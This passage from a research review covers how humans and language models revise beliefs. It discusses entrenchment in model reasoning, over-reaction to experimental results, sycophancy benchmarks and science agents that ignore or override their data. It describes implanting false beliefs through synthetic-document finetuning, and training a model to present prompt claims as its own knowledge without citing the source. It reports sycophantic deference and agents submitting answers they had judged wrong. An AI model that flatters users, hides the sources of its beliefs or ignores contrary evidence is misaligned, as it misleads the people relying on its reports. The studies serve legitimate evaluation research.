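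*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports a study designed to meet Kahan's objections. It used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number, and one of the original researchers confirmed that the panel was suitable. It covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read a table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control alone, the political gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This reverses the original pattern, although the difference between the halves could have been chance.

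Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier success by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results, including Persson's. The success was an Australian study of climate data, Nurse and Grant's *I’ll See It When I Believe It* (2019). Given this record, I don't think anyone should cite motivated numeracy as an established fact about intelligent people. The political gap itself is better supported, and was still 8 points after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what people already believed about each policy.

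People can become much more responsive to evidence even if the gap in their accuracy stays constant. Suppose supporters of a gun ban who are bad with numbers read a table correctly 55% of the time when it favours the ban and 45% of the time when it doesn't. They say the ban works in 55% of cases whatever the data show, so the data have no effect on their answers. Suppose more numerate supporters are right 75% and 65% of the time. They say the ban works in 75% of cases when the data favour it and in 35% when they don't. The data move their answers by 40 points, although the gap in accuracy is still 10 points. If Stagnaro and colleagues are right, ability makes people more responsive to evidence on this task without making them more even-handed.

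The cause of the gap is less clear. Someone may misread a table out of party loyalty, or because the result contradicts what she already believes. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans similar tables about masks, vaccines and other pandemic topics, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. But on a question without political content, about 86% said the table showed that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with seasonal flu, averaged over versions that did show this and versions that didn't. Their expectations seem to have been enough to make them misread the data, even without a political motive.

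Yu and Opfer's own experiment also points to prior belief. Among 1,000 American adults, they found no motivated numeracy when they classified people by politics, but they did find it when they classified people by their prior beliefs about the topic. It appeared for gun bans and also for skin creams, a topic that did not involve party loyalty. However, they had not originally planned this analysis, and Stagnaro and colleagues looked for a similar interaction with prior beliefs and found none.

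Training and professional incentives don't remove the problem either. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied how 1,096 psychologists revised their confidence in published findings. They revised it substantially, but less than the evidence warranted.

### Openness to revision and good forecasts

If intelligence doesn't determine how fairly people treat evidence, one possible explanation for the differences between them is actively open-minded thinking, the disposition to look for reasons why one might be wrong and to give them fair weight. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as the claim that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. The answers are self-reports, so it matters whether they predict performance.

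Forecasting tournaments provide a test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, scored more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 world events over two years. Cognitive ability and political knowledge predicted accuracy, but so did open-mindedness and how often people updated their forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that the strongest predictor of becoming one of the very best forecasters was commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself. It was roughly three times as powerful as intelligence, the next strongest predictor.

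That ratio probably overstates the difference. The forecasters were well above average in intelligence, and a narrow range of scores makes intelligence a weaker predictor. People who update often also tend to work harder and follow the news more closely, and a forecast revised the day before an event uses information that nobody had a month earlier. So the ratio does not isolate the effect of open-mindedness. Still, the results suggest that intelligence scores don't reflect everything that makes people accurate, even in a task that rewards them only for being right.

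### What carries over to machines

Studies of people support the weak reading of the claim that capability doesn't bring updating, because they show that a generally intelligent mind can reason well and still be no fairer than average to the opposing side. They don't estimate how often this will happen in machines. Human brains are all built to much the same plan, and the studies compare people who differ modestly in ability. We can't use a near-zero correlation among students to predict how a system will behave if it is much more capable than any person or learned in a different way.

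Whether a human bias carries over to machines also depends on its cause. If people misread evidence mainly to keep their friends, a machine without friends might not have the bias, but its developers could create a similar incentive by rewarding it for agreeing with users or defending its earlier answers. If the cause is prior belief, a machine could have the same bias without any social motive, and only experiments on language models can show whether they do. The forecasters had an incentive to be accurate because their scores depended on what happened. Developers can score a machine the same way on questions whose answers soon become known.

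## How language models revise their stated beliefs

No event will settle a question such as whether a tax is fair, so developers can't score a model's answer to it as they would a forecast. They can still test whether the model revises its answer sensibly, because Bayes' rule restricts how beliefs may change over time, and developers can check that restriction without knowing the truth.

### A test that needs no right answers

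If a forecaster says that the chance of rain on Saturday is 70%, but expects to be saying 80% by Friday, she should say 80% now. Whatever makes her expect the rise is a reason she already has. This is the martingale property: an agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. For a claim H and the possible pieces of evidence e,

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H \text{ and } e) = P(H)$$

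The founder who gave her venture a 60% chance of success had a test that would raise her estimate to 86% with probability 56% and lower it to 27% with probability 44%. The average of those two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60%. She can expect her belief to change a lot, and even think it more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so the two cancel out on average.

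To test a language model, a researcher can record its beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons, and fit a line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

where b_prior is the first belief, Δb is the change in it, and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. If nobody can predict the changes from the first beliefs, the slope β₁ is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, call this belief entrenchment and use the slope as their score. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to fall back towards the middle, which is what happens when an agent over-reacts. Someone who jumps to 95% after one good result will usually have to come down again.

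A slope can also differ from zero because the first beliefs were badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster is underconfident, so that 90% of the claims she puts at 70% turn out to be true, and only 10% of those she puts at 30%. As evidence comes in, her high beliefs will rise on average and her low ones will fall, producing a positive slope even if she follows Bayes' rule exactly. Overconfident first beliefs produce a negative slope. The slope therefore tests the starting beliefs and the updating together.

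### Entrenchment during reasoning

He and colleagues tested six models, all released before mid-2025, on three kinds of question. Forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Others came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The model either reasoned alone in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o then read the text as a judge and gave a probability after each step.

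When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task had a positive score. The average score was 0.04 for forecasting, 0.09 for paper decisions and 0.10 for opinions. At a score of 0.10, two beliefs that start 20 percentage points apart will be about 22 points apart after one step of reasoning. If the same score held for ten steps, the gap would grow to about 52 points, even though the model had learned nothing new.

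Asking the models to be open-minded barely helped. Telling them to consider that they might be wrong lowered the average score from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072, while telling them to argue only for their existing view raised it to 0.082. In people, a warning to set opinions aside helps the more able reasoners, but these models seem to have gained little from a similar instruction.

Entrenchment was also associated with worse forecasts. The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. When models forecast with a chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one that was worse. The entrenchment is therefore unlikely to be a correction of underconfident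 first beliefs, since that should have improved the forecasts. He and colleagues did not find the same link for paper decisions, and suggest that the decisions themselves are too noisy.

Most of the models were about equally entrenched, but DeepSeek R1 was clearly less entrenched than the others. Its developers had trained it to reason at length using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. R1's result is some evidence that better reasoners are less entrenched, but one model can't establish a trend, and even R1 had a positive entrenchment score in all nine of its chain-of-thought tests.

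The score also may not measure the belief of the model that wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o was instructed to read each step as an independent observer and give its own probability, so a one-sided argument could raise the score even if the model that wrote it was no more confident than before. Two people who rated small samples mostly agreed with GPT-4o (the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72), so the scores reflect something readers notice. I read the scores as a measure of how one-sided the reasoning becomes, which matters to anyone who relies on that reasoning.

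### Over-reaction to new results

In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to plan laboratory experiments. In one task, a model looked for the best base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction, out of 1,728 possible combinations. It proposed five combinations at a time, received the measured results from a published dataset, and had ten rounds to find a good one. Another model read its reasoning in each round and estimated how likely each option was to belong to the best combination.

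Besides measuring the slope, the researchers compared how far the beliefs moved with how much uncertainty the movement removed. The two are equal on average for an agent that follows Bayes' rule, if movement is measured by squared changes. For example, someone who swings from 50% to 90% and back to 50% has moved a long way but is as uncertain as before.

Random errors by the judge make any agent seem to over-react, which biases both measures. If a model's belief stays at 50% throughout but the judge misreads it as 60% in one round, the next reading will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have retreated from a high belief. Akke and colleagues corrected for this by using the belief from one round earlier to cancel the shared error. They tested the correction on a simulated agent that updated perfectly, with noise added to its beliefs. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, and the corrected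 slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

After the correction, every model still over-reacted on all six datasets where the researchers could measure beliefs. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments each model chose. These inferred beliefs agreed fairly well with the stated ones (a correlation of 0.76) and showed the same over-reaction, so emphatic language can't fully explain it. Part of the agreement may be artificial, because the judge could often see the chosen experiments in the reasoning.

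The first results moved beliefs about three times as much as later ones. Overconfident starting beliefs may explain some of this, since a model that begins with an overconfident guess has to make a large correction even if it updates perfectly. The judge's estimates were clearly overconfident, though Akke and colleagues can't say whether the overconfidence came from the judge or the models. The models still over-reacted in later rounds, where this explanation is less convincing because, the researchers think, the data had by then replaced most of the original guess.

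The models also stayed too close to past results. They mentioned exploring new options in their reasoning in 92% of cases, but they mostly proposed small variations on combinations they had already tried. When the researchers removed the table of past results from the prompt and left the model with a statistical tool that had learned from the same results, the model explored more widely, but this had no consistent effect on its success. No version of the models clearly beat the average statistical method. An agent like this responds to evidence but does not adjust its beliefs by the right amount.

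### Why the two results differ

The source of the evidence is the most likely explanation. The entrenched models received no new facts while they reasoned. They wrote each argument themselves, and a model that leans one way can keep writing arguments for that side. The models that over-reacted received outside measurements, which could contradict them. Akke and colleagues interpret the contrast similarly. A single model could have both faults, drifting towards its first opinion while it reasons and then over-reacting when a result arrives.

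The earlier study's debates, in which a second copy of the model supplied opposing arguments, give this explanation weak support. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, though none was clearly different from zero. In the other two tasks, nearly all were positive.

The subject of the task seems to matter less. Akke and colleagues removed the chemistry in stages. In one version they replaced most of the substances' names with labels such as "ligand_1", and in another the model chose among items such as cars, animals and trees without knowing what the scores meant. It over-reacted about equally in every version, so a lack of background knowledge can't be the cause. In the earlier study, too, changing the task altered the amount of entrenchment but seldom turned it into over-reaction.

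Neither team varied the length of reasoning while keeping everything else fixed. The newer models reasoned before each choice and still over-reacted, so reasoning doesn't always produce entrenchment. But the studies used different models, judges and definitions of belief, any of which might contribute to the difference in results. Random errors by the judge are an unlikely cause, since they lower the slope, and the earlier study found positive slopes even without correction. A better experiment would ask the same models the same questions, having them think without new information in some trials and giving them a new fact in others.

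These results give little support to the idea that more capable models update by closer to the right amount. The five newer models are much stronger than most of the six older ones, and they over-reacted by similar amounts. If stronger models were better at updating, their slopes should have been near zero.

### Giving way to the user

A model may also change its answer because the user disagrees. Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user, or flattery, and a model that changes a stated belief for this reason does so without evidence. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion can itself be evidence. If a user thinks a negotiation will fail, she may have noticed something the model doesn't know, and a model that slightly lowers its estimate of the chance of success isn't necessarily flattering her.

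*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measures sycophancy by changing only who holds an opinion. The models tested estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would accept it. One version of each question contained no opinion, another gave the opinion of a named third person, and the last gave the same opinion as the user's own. The researchers treat any extra shift in a model's estimate when the opinion is the user's rather than the third person's as sycophancy, and they measure it in log odds.

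The researchers also asked each model for its prior and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome did and did not occur. They used these answers to calculate the posterior under Bayes' rule, then compared it with the model's stated posterior. For example, if a model gives a prior of 50% and estimates that the evidence is twice as likely if the outcome occurs as if it doesn't, its posterior should be 67%. If it gives 90% instead, its error is 23 points. The table shows the typical error when nobody has offered an opinion.

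| Model | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's (log odds) | Where that shift would take a belief of 50% | Typical departure from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.16 | 76% | 31 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.62 | 65% | 29 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.35 | 59% | 45 points |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 0.20 | 55% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 52% | 20 points |
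| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 52% | 27 points |

The larger models gave much less extra weight to the user's opinion, but their errors did not shrink correspondingly. Mistral made larger errors than either of the small Llama models, and Phi-4 did about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5. The models come from different companies, so training may account for the differences as much as size does. Still, a model can become better at resisting the user's opinion without becoming much better at applying its own probabilities.

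Deferring to a user can accidentally make a model's estimate more accurate. Suppose a model's own figures imply 80%, but it cautiously says 65%. If the user then says she expects the outcome, and the model moves to 75%, its error falls from 15 points to 5. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in most of their models. They rightly don't count it as better reasoning, because the same model would have raised its estimate just as readily if its first answer had been too high.

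*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separated argument from pressure more directly. It used 36 scenarios, each with a claim to judge, such as whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The researchers could add to each scenario a relevant fact, a demand from someone with a stake in the answer, or both. The fact and the demand favoured the same conclusion, but the demand contained no new information. The model then gave a probability, a verdict (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommended action.

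The effect of a fact or a demand is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer moved towards the favoured conclusion, minus the share in which it moved away. In Qwen3-8B, a small model, new facts mainly changed what the model said was true, with an effect of 0.35 on its verdicts and −0.04 on its recommended actions. Demands mainly changed what it said to do, with an effect of 0.12 on verdicts and 0.18 on recommended actions. A developer who checked only the verdicts would have missed the larger effect of demands on recommendations.

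However, this reversal did not appear in another set of results for the same model and scenarios, where facts had more effect than pressure on the recommendations too. Several differences between models also shrank or changed direction when Guo and Cui used the same sampling settings for both. When the researchers asked for the same verdict three times, Llama 3.1-8B gave the same answer every time in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% for Qwen. If a model's answer can change when the prompt hasn't, a single change after new evidence is only a weak sign that the model updated on it.

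Telling a model to resist pressure can make it overcorrect. When Gemma3-12B was given such an instruction, its probabilities moved less in the direction of the pressure but more overall, because some now moved the opposite way. A model that lowers its estimate because a manager wanted it higher is still reacting to the manager. An instruction that also told the model to update on relevant evidence worked better, and made Gemma respond more strongly to the facts while under pressure. Guo and Cui tested the instructions on only 12 scenarios and on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

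### False beliefs added by training

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and see whether contrary evidence removes it. In synthetic document finetuning, they have one model write thousands of news stories, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, then train another model further on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, using 40,000 documents for each. They ran most of their tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

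One of the claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether it influenced tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the claims influenced such tasks. The same was true when the researchers only put a claim in the prompt, but the model then often gave it up when someone challenged it.

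The beliefs from training were much firmer. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false, and asked them to answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief only slightly. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out its contradictions. The trained models usually kept the belief, and often tried to persuade Claude that it was wrong.

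Whether a claim took hold depended on how plausible it was. The models readily accepted invented events and most technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Their belief in blatant falsehoods broke down more easily under scrutiny. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a false belief is harder to protect when it conflicts with many other things an agent knows.

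Longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether the models found the error. Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, think for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one case the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice, considered both temperatures and settled on 450°F. Models seldom reversed a conclusion they had reached early in their reasoning, which resembles the entrenchment found with the slope test.

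Slocum and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that implanted false beliefs were at least as deep in the larger ones. A larger model's extra knowledge may help it connect a false claim with the rest of what it has learned, and so defend the claim, rather than help it find contradictions.

Accepting the claim isn't obviously a failure of reasoning. If 40,000 independent documents agreed that cakes bake at 450°F, anyone should take the claim seriously. The actual training documents all came from one source, so they should count for little more than one document, but the model gets no instruction in training to count them that way. The model fails more clearly later, when it has been told that something in its training was false and still doesn't search effectively for the error.

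The researchers also tested whether the models internally represented the claims as false. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, except for the blatantly false ones. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted claims, could pick out all but the most plausible. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those claims, since the probe may have detected some peculiarity of the invented documents.

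Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim that appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They counted the model as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 other claims, and to 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up these beliefs more easily than beliefs instilled by training on each claim separately.

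The original model often agreed with a claim too, but it cited the prompt as its source. The trained model presented the claim as its own knowledge and sometimes invented authorities to support it. The original model's response is better for an agent that has to weigh evidence, because an agent that remembers why it believes something can reconsider when the source turns out to be unreliable.

To stop the model from still referring to the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded it for acting on a claim without naming the claim's source. The measured rate of belief rose on several tests, but they warn that training against this measure made the measure harder to trust. They therefore checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal activity, and found little sign of them. Developers who reward a model for stating well-revised beliefs will need a similar independent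 check.

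## Whether research agents follow their data

Unlike the models that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F, a research agent can test its beliefs, because it chooses an experiment, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* examines how agents use the evidence they collect, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains.

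In some of the domains, such as molecular simulation, an agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure correctly. In others it has to discover something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contains, how a network of resistors is wired, or which molecule produced a set of spectra. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and returns the results.

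### Counting unused evidence

To study the reasoning, the researchers turned a sample of traces, the written records of the runs, into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about the evidence, or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between steps, such as from a hypothesis to the test that checks it, from evidence to the judgment it informs, or from an old hypothesis to a revised one, and supported each arrow with a quotation. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. Evidence with no arrow leading out of it was collected but never used, which they call evidence non-uptake. A trace with no arrow from an old hypothesis to a revised one contains no updating.

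The agent left evidence unused in 68% of the traces and never updated a belief in 71%. In 26%, a refutation led the agent to revise its hypothesis. Only 7% of the traces contained several independent tests of the same hypothesis.

These figures count a trace if the pattern occurs in it even once, so longer traces are more likely to count. If an agent has a 5% chance of leaving each result unused, it will leave evidence unused in about 40% of traces with 10 results and 79% of traces with 30, even though it is equally careful in both. The 26% is a share of all traces, including those with no refutation, so it doesn't measure how often a refutation changed an agent's mind. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise, but it still counts towards the 71%.

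The coding also involves some judgement. In one trace, an agent trying to identify a molecule requested a list of candidates and received 20, including the correct one. It then guessed structures one at a time, and the coder marked the list as unused. But the agent had written that it was "looking back at the isomers list" and would focus on one type of molecule, so it may have used the list badly instead of ignoring it.

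Three experts reviewed the labels that Sonnet 4.5 had assigned to 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of those labels. However, agreeing with an existing label is easier than producing the same one independently, and the experts seldom rejected the same labels. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models under test.

An agent's failure is easier to see when it writes down a contradiction and then disregards it. One agent proposed a molecule, simulated its spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It concluded that the proposed molecule could not be correct, but still submitted it as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

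Other agents show no sign of having noticed the evidence. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes an experiment that placed solutions where agents would come across them while working. On SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs, some agents displayed the solution on their screens and didn't use it. In more than 96% of those cases, they never mentioned it. A language model that read the traces found that the agents almost always ignored the solution rather than rejecting it, as they might have if they had suspected a trap.

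These two failures may need different remedies. A reminder to review the evidence might help an agent that never registers a result, but it might not help the agent with the wrong molecule, which had already reviewed its evidence.

### How much depends on the model

The stronger models completed more tasks, but the study concludes that their reasoning had much the same structure as that of the weaker models. Its figures only partly support this. The table gives the share of traces in which each pattern appeared.

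| What the agent does | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves some evidence unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revises a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Never revises a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Leaves a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, revised its hypotheses after a refutation about twice as often as GPT-4o. It also left evidence unused most often, perhaps because it called more tools and so had more results to overlook. The size of the difference in revision rates is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper's appendix puts refutation-driven revision at only 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o.

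The researchers also estimated what determines an agent's success. They quizzed each model on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires, and used the answers to estimate its abilities. They then used a statistical model to predict success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

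These percentages describe success at the tasks, and an agent can succeed while wasting evidence. They also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds were simple and similar, so the comparison could understate how much scaffolds matter.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the same figures to argue that scaffolding alone will not correct these failures. Two of the researchers also worked on the original study. But that study tested no scaffold with long-term planning or debate between agents, and it coded traces from only one of its two scaffolds. And in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, a protocol for recording beliefs was enough to make agents revise them.

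Another experiment gives better support for the pessimistic view. The researchers started new runs partway through old ones, so that an agent inherited another run's reasoning and results. When the task was to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution, inheriting the first step or two of a successful run did not help. Agents improved only when they inherited nearly all of the successful run. When they inherited all but the last step or two of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less. They seldom recovered from a bad line of reasoning, even though they could see its results. Part of the fall may have occurred because the failed run had already used up much of a limited sample.

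All three models are now out of date, and newer ones may use evidence better. To find out, researchers need to test newer models with a better method than reading traces.

### Changing the data

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* proves that no single run can establish whether an answer came from the data. For any run, there could be two agents that would both produce the same full record and answer from the original file, but would respond differently if someone altered the file so that the evidence pointed to another answer. One would change its answer and the other would keep it. A grader who sees only the original run has the same information about both agents, so it must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

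Like Yudkowsky's trapdoor, the argument rules out a guarantee but doesn't establish how common the bad case is. If the record shows that an agent calculated the right average and cited it, the answer probably came from the data. To be surer, one has to change the data and run the agent again to see whether its answer changes.

The researchers did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from a biology benchmark. Each question came with data on gene activity in individual cells. The researchers chose in advance a statistic for each question that would identify the answer the data supported. They then made three altered versions of the files. The first shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples but kept the evidence. The second removed the evidence for the answer, and the third made the data support a different option. The agents received the same prompt every time and had no access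 to the web.

One question was which gene scientists had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1, and in the original data PECAM1 is the option most specific to those cells. The researchers withdrew this evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left". The researchers reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that PAX7 marked the endothelial cells. Opus 5.5 again answered PECAM1.

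The researchers use such sets of runs to calculate evidence-grounded accuracy, the share of cases in which an agent meets three conditions:

1. It answers correctly on the original data.
2. When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or reports that the data can't support one.
3. When the evidence points to another option, it chooses that option.

The agents attempted the PECAM1 question 16 times on each version of the file, and all 16 answers on the original data were correct, for an accuracy of 100%. In three cases, all from Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent also reported that the evidence was missing and switched to PAX7 after the reversal. In two others, it switched to PAX7 but had not reported the missing evidence. In the remaining 11, it answered PECAM1 throughout. Evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

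Across the 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation can't explain the drop, because shuffling and renaming changed the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

The measure is strict, though. The two agents that switched to PAX7 without reporting the missing gene had clearly responded to the data. When PECAM1 was missing, they could still reach it by ruling out the other three options, which are known markers of other cell types. About a fifth of the Claude models' correct answers fit this pattern, and counting them would raise the 41% to roughly 60%.

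| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni, a biology agent running Sonnet 5 | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

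Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, but the sample is far too small to establish that more capable models follow evidence less. The 95% interval for how often an agent follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80% for Opus 5.5 and from 52% to 91% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku also scored higher because it changed its answer when evidence was missing, without saying that anything was wrong. If agents must explicitly report the problem to meet the second condition, every agent scores between 17% and 28%.

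The sample is small because the researchers could settle only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions with a single statistic. They dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer.

### Answers the agents already knew

The models could answer most of the questions without data, so their background knowledge may have overridden what the files showed. To test this, the researchers took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name, in both the question and its data, with a meaningless code. The statistics still supported the same options.

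Without data, the Claude models' accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 27%, about the level of guessing. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. The models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The two GPT models changed similarly. All of these models could therefore analyse the data well enough to follow a reversal, but often did not when they recognised the genes.

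One comparison fits this explanation less well. A model followed the reversal in 62% of runs on questions it had answered correctly without data, and in 57% on the others, where background knowledge should have interfered less. The experiment with hidden names is better evidence because it changes what the same model can recall about the same question, while this comparison uses different questions.

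Hiding the names helped less when the evidence was missing. The Claude models still gave the original answer in about half of those runs, often because they had ruled out the other three options. When an agent detects a change in the data but its answer doesn't reflect it, the researchers call this "noticing without acting". The question format partly caused this by forcing the agent to choose one of the options. When the researchers added an option for insufficient data, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with missing evidence and never with intact data. The benchmark credit they earned by giving the original answer when evidence was missing fell from 77% to 31%.

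The new option made much less difference after a reversal, when the data did support an answer. Agents also had little to gain by following the reversed data, because the benchmark still marked the original answer as correct. A language model also graded shortened records of the runs against the official answer. Given one run that followed the reversed data and one that did not, it preferred the run that followed the data only about 12% of the time, but 83% of the time when its instructions said that matching the official answer was not enough. Developers who train agents on scores based on matching the official answer could teach them to ignore surprising data.

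### When an agent should distrust the data

A good scientist doesn't trust every data file. Rhodopsin is a light-sensitive protein found in the eye's rod cells, but in one reversed file its gene was most active in the cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that the gene's column "looks mis-annotated" and gave rods as its answer, based on what it called known biology.

Bayes' rule can support that answer. Suppose an agent gives odds of 10,000 to 1 that the gene is most active in rods, and expects 1% of files to have swapped labels. A result like this has a probability of 1% if the textbooks are right, because the labels would have to be swapped, and 99% if the textbooks are wrong. The odds in favour of rods fall to 10,000 × 1/99, or about 100 to 1. The agent should still answer rods, but it should also report that it is about 99% sure the file is faulty.

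The experiment with hidden names can't show whether the agents were stubborn or sensible, because an agent with excellent judgement would also follow reversed data more often when it had no background knowledge that contradicted the data. The wording of some questions also makes it more reasonable to disregard the data. When asked which gene scientists used to identify a type of cell, an agent can reasonably answer from its knowledge of what scientists do, whatever the file contains.

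However, sensible distrust doesn't explain most of the failures, since most of the agents that kept their original answers never mentioned a conflict. Some reversals also looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells. A careful scientist would have little reason to doubt those, but agents followed them only 67% of the time, compared with 61% for all reversals.

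The agents reported some doubt when required to state whether the data supported their answers. After a reversal, only 13% of those that kept the original answer claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the reversed data. A developer could therefore catch many cases of an agent keeping its original answer by reading that statement alongside the answer.

Data that contradict accepted theory are sometimes correct. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal with a five-fold symmetry that was thought to be impossible. Other scientists were hostile for years, but the crystals were real, and he later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues, who cite this case, expect that a statistical model would have discarded his result because it contradicted the published literature. They didn't test this, but the agents that kept their answers without mentioning a conflict give some reason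 to worry.

A scientist who distrusts a result can repeat the measurement. In the rhodopsin example, a second independent file with the same result would reduce the odds from about 100 to 1 in favor of rods to roughly even, and a third would make them about 100 to 1 against. An agent with background knowledge should therefore ask for more data and eventually change its answer if the result repeats. These experiments couldn't test that, because each agent had only the files for its question.

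Human scientists can be stubborn too, but Bisht and colleagues argue that peer review and replication correct them, and doubt that consulting several AI systems would work as well. They asked 12 models to propose new hypotheses based on published papers. For one set of papers, proposals from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 for repeated proposals from a single model. A second model may therefore add little variety, although models that propose similar hypotheses won't necessarily misread the same data.

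### When there is nothing to recall

If background knowledge caused all these failures, agents should use evidence well when they have no such knowledge. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 genes with invented names and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block a gene's activity and see how the organism responded. The agent then had to name the fault and propose a change that would make the organism healthy again.

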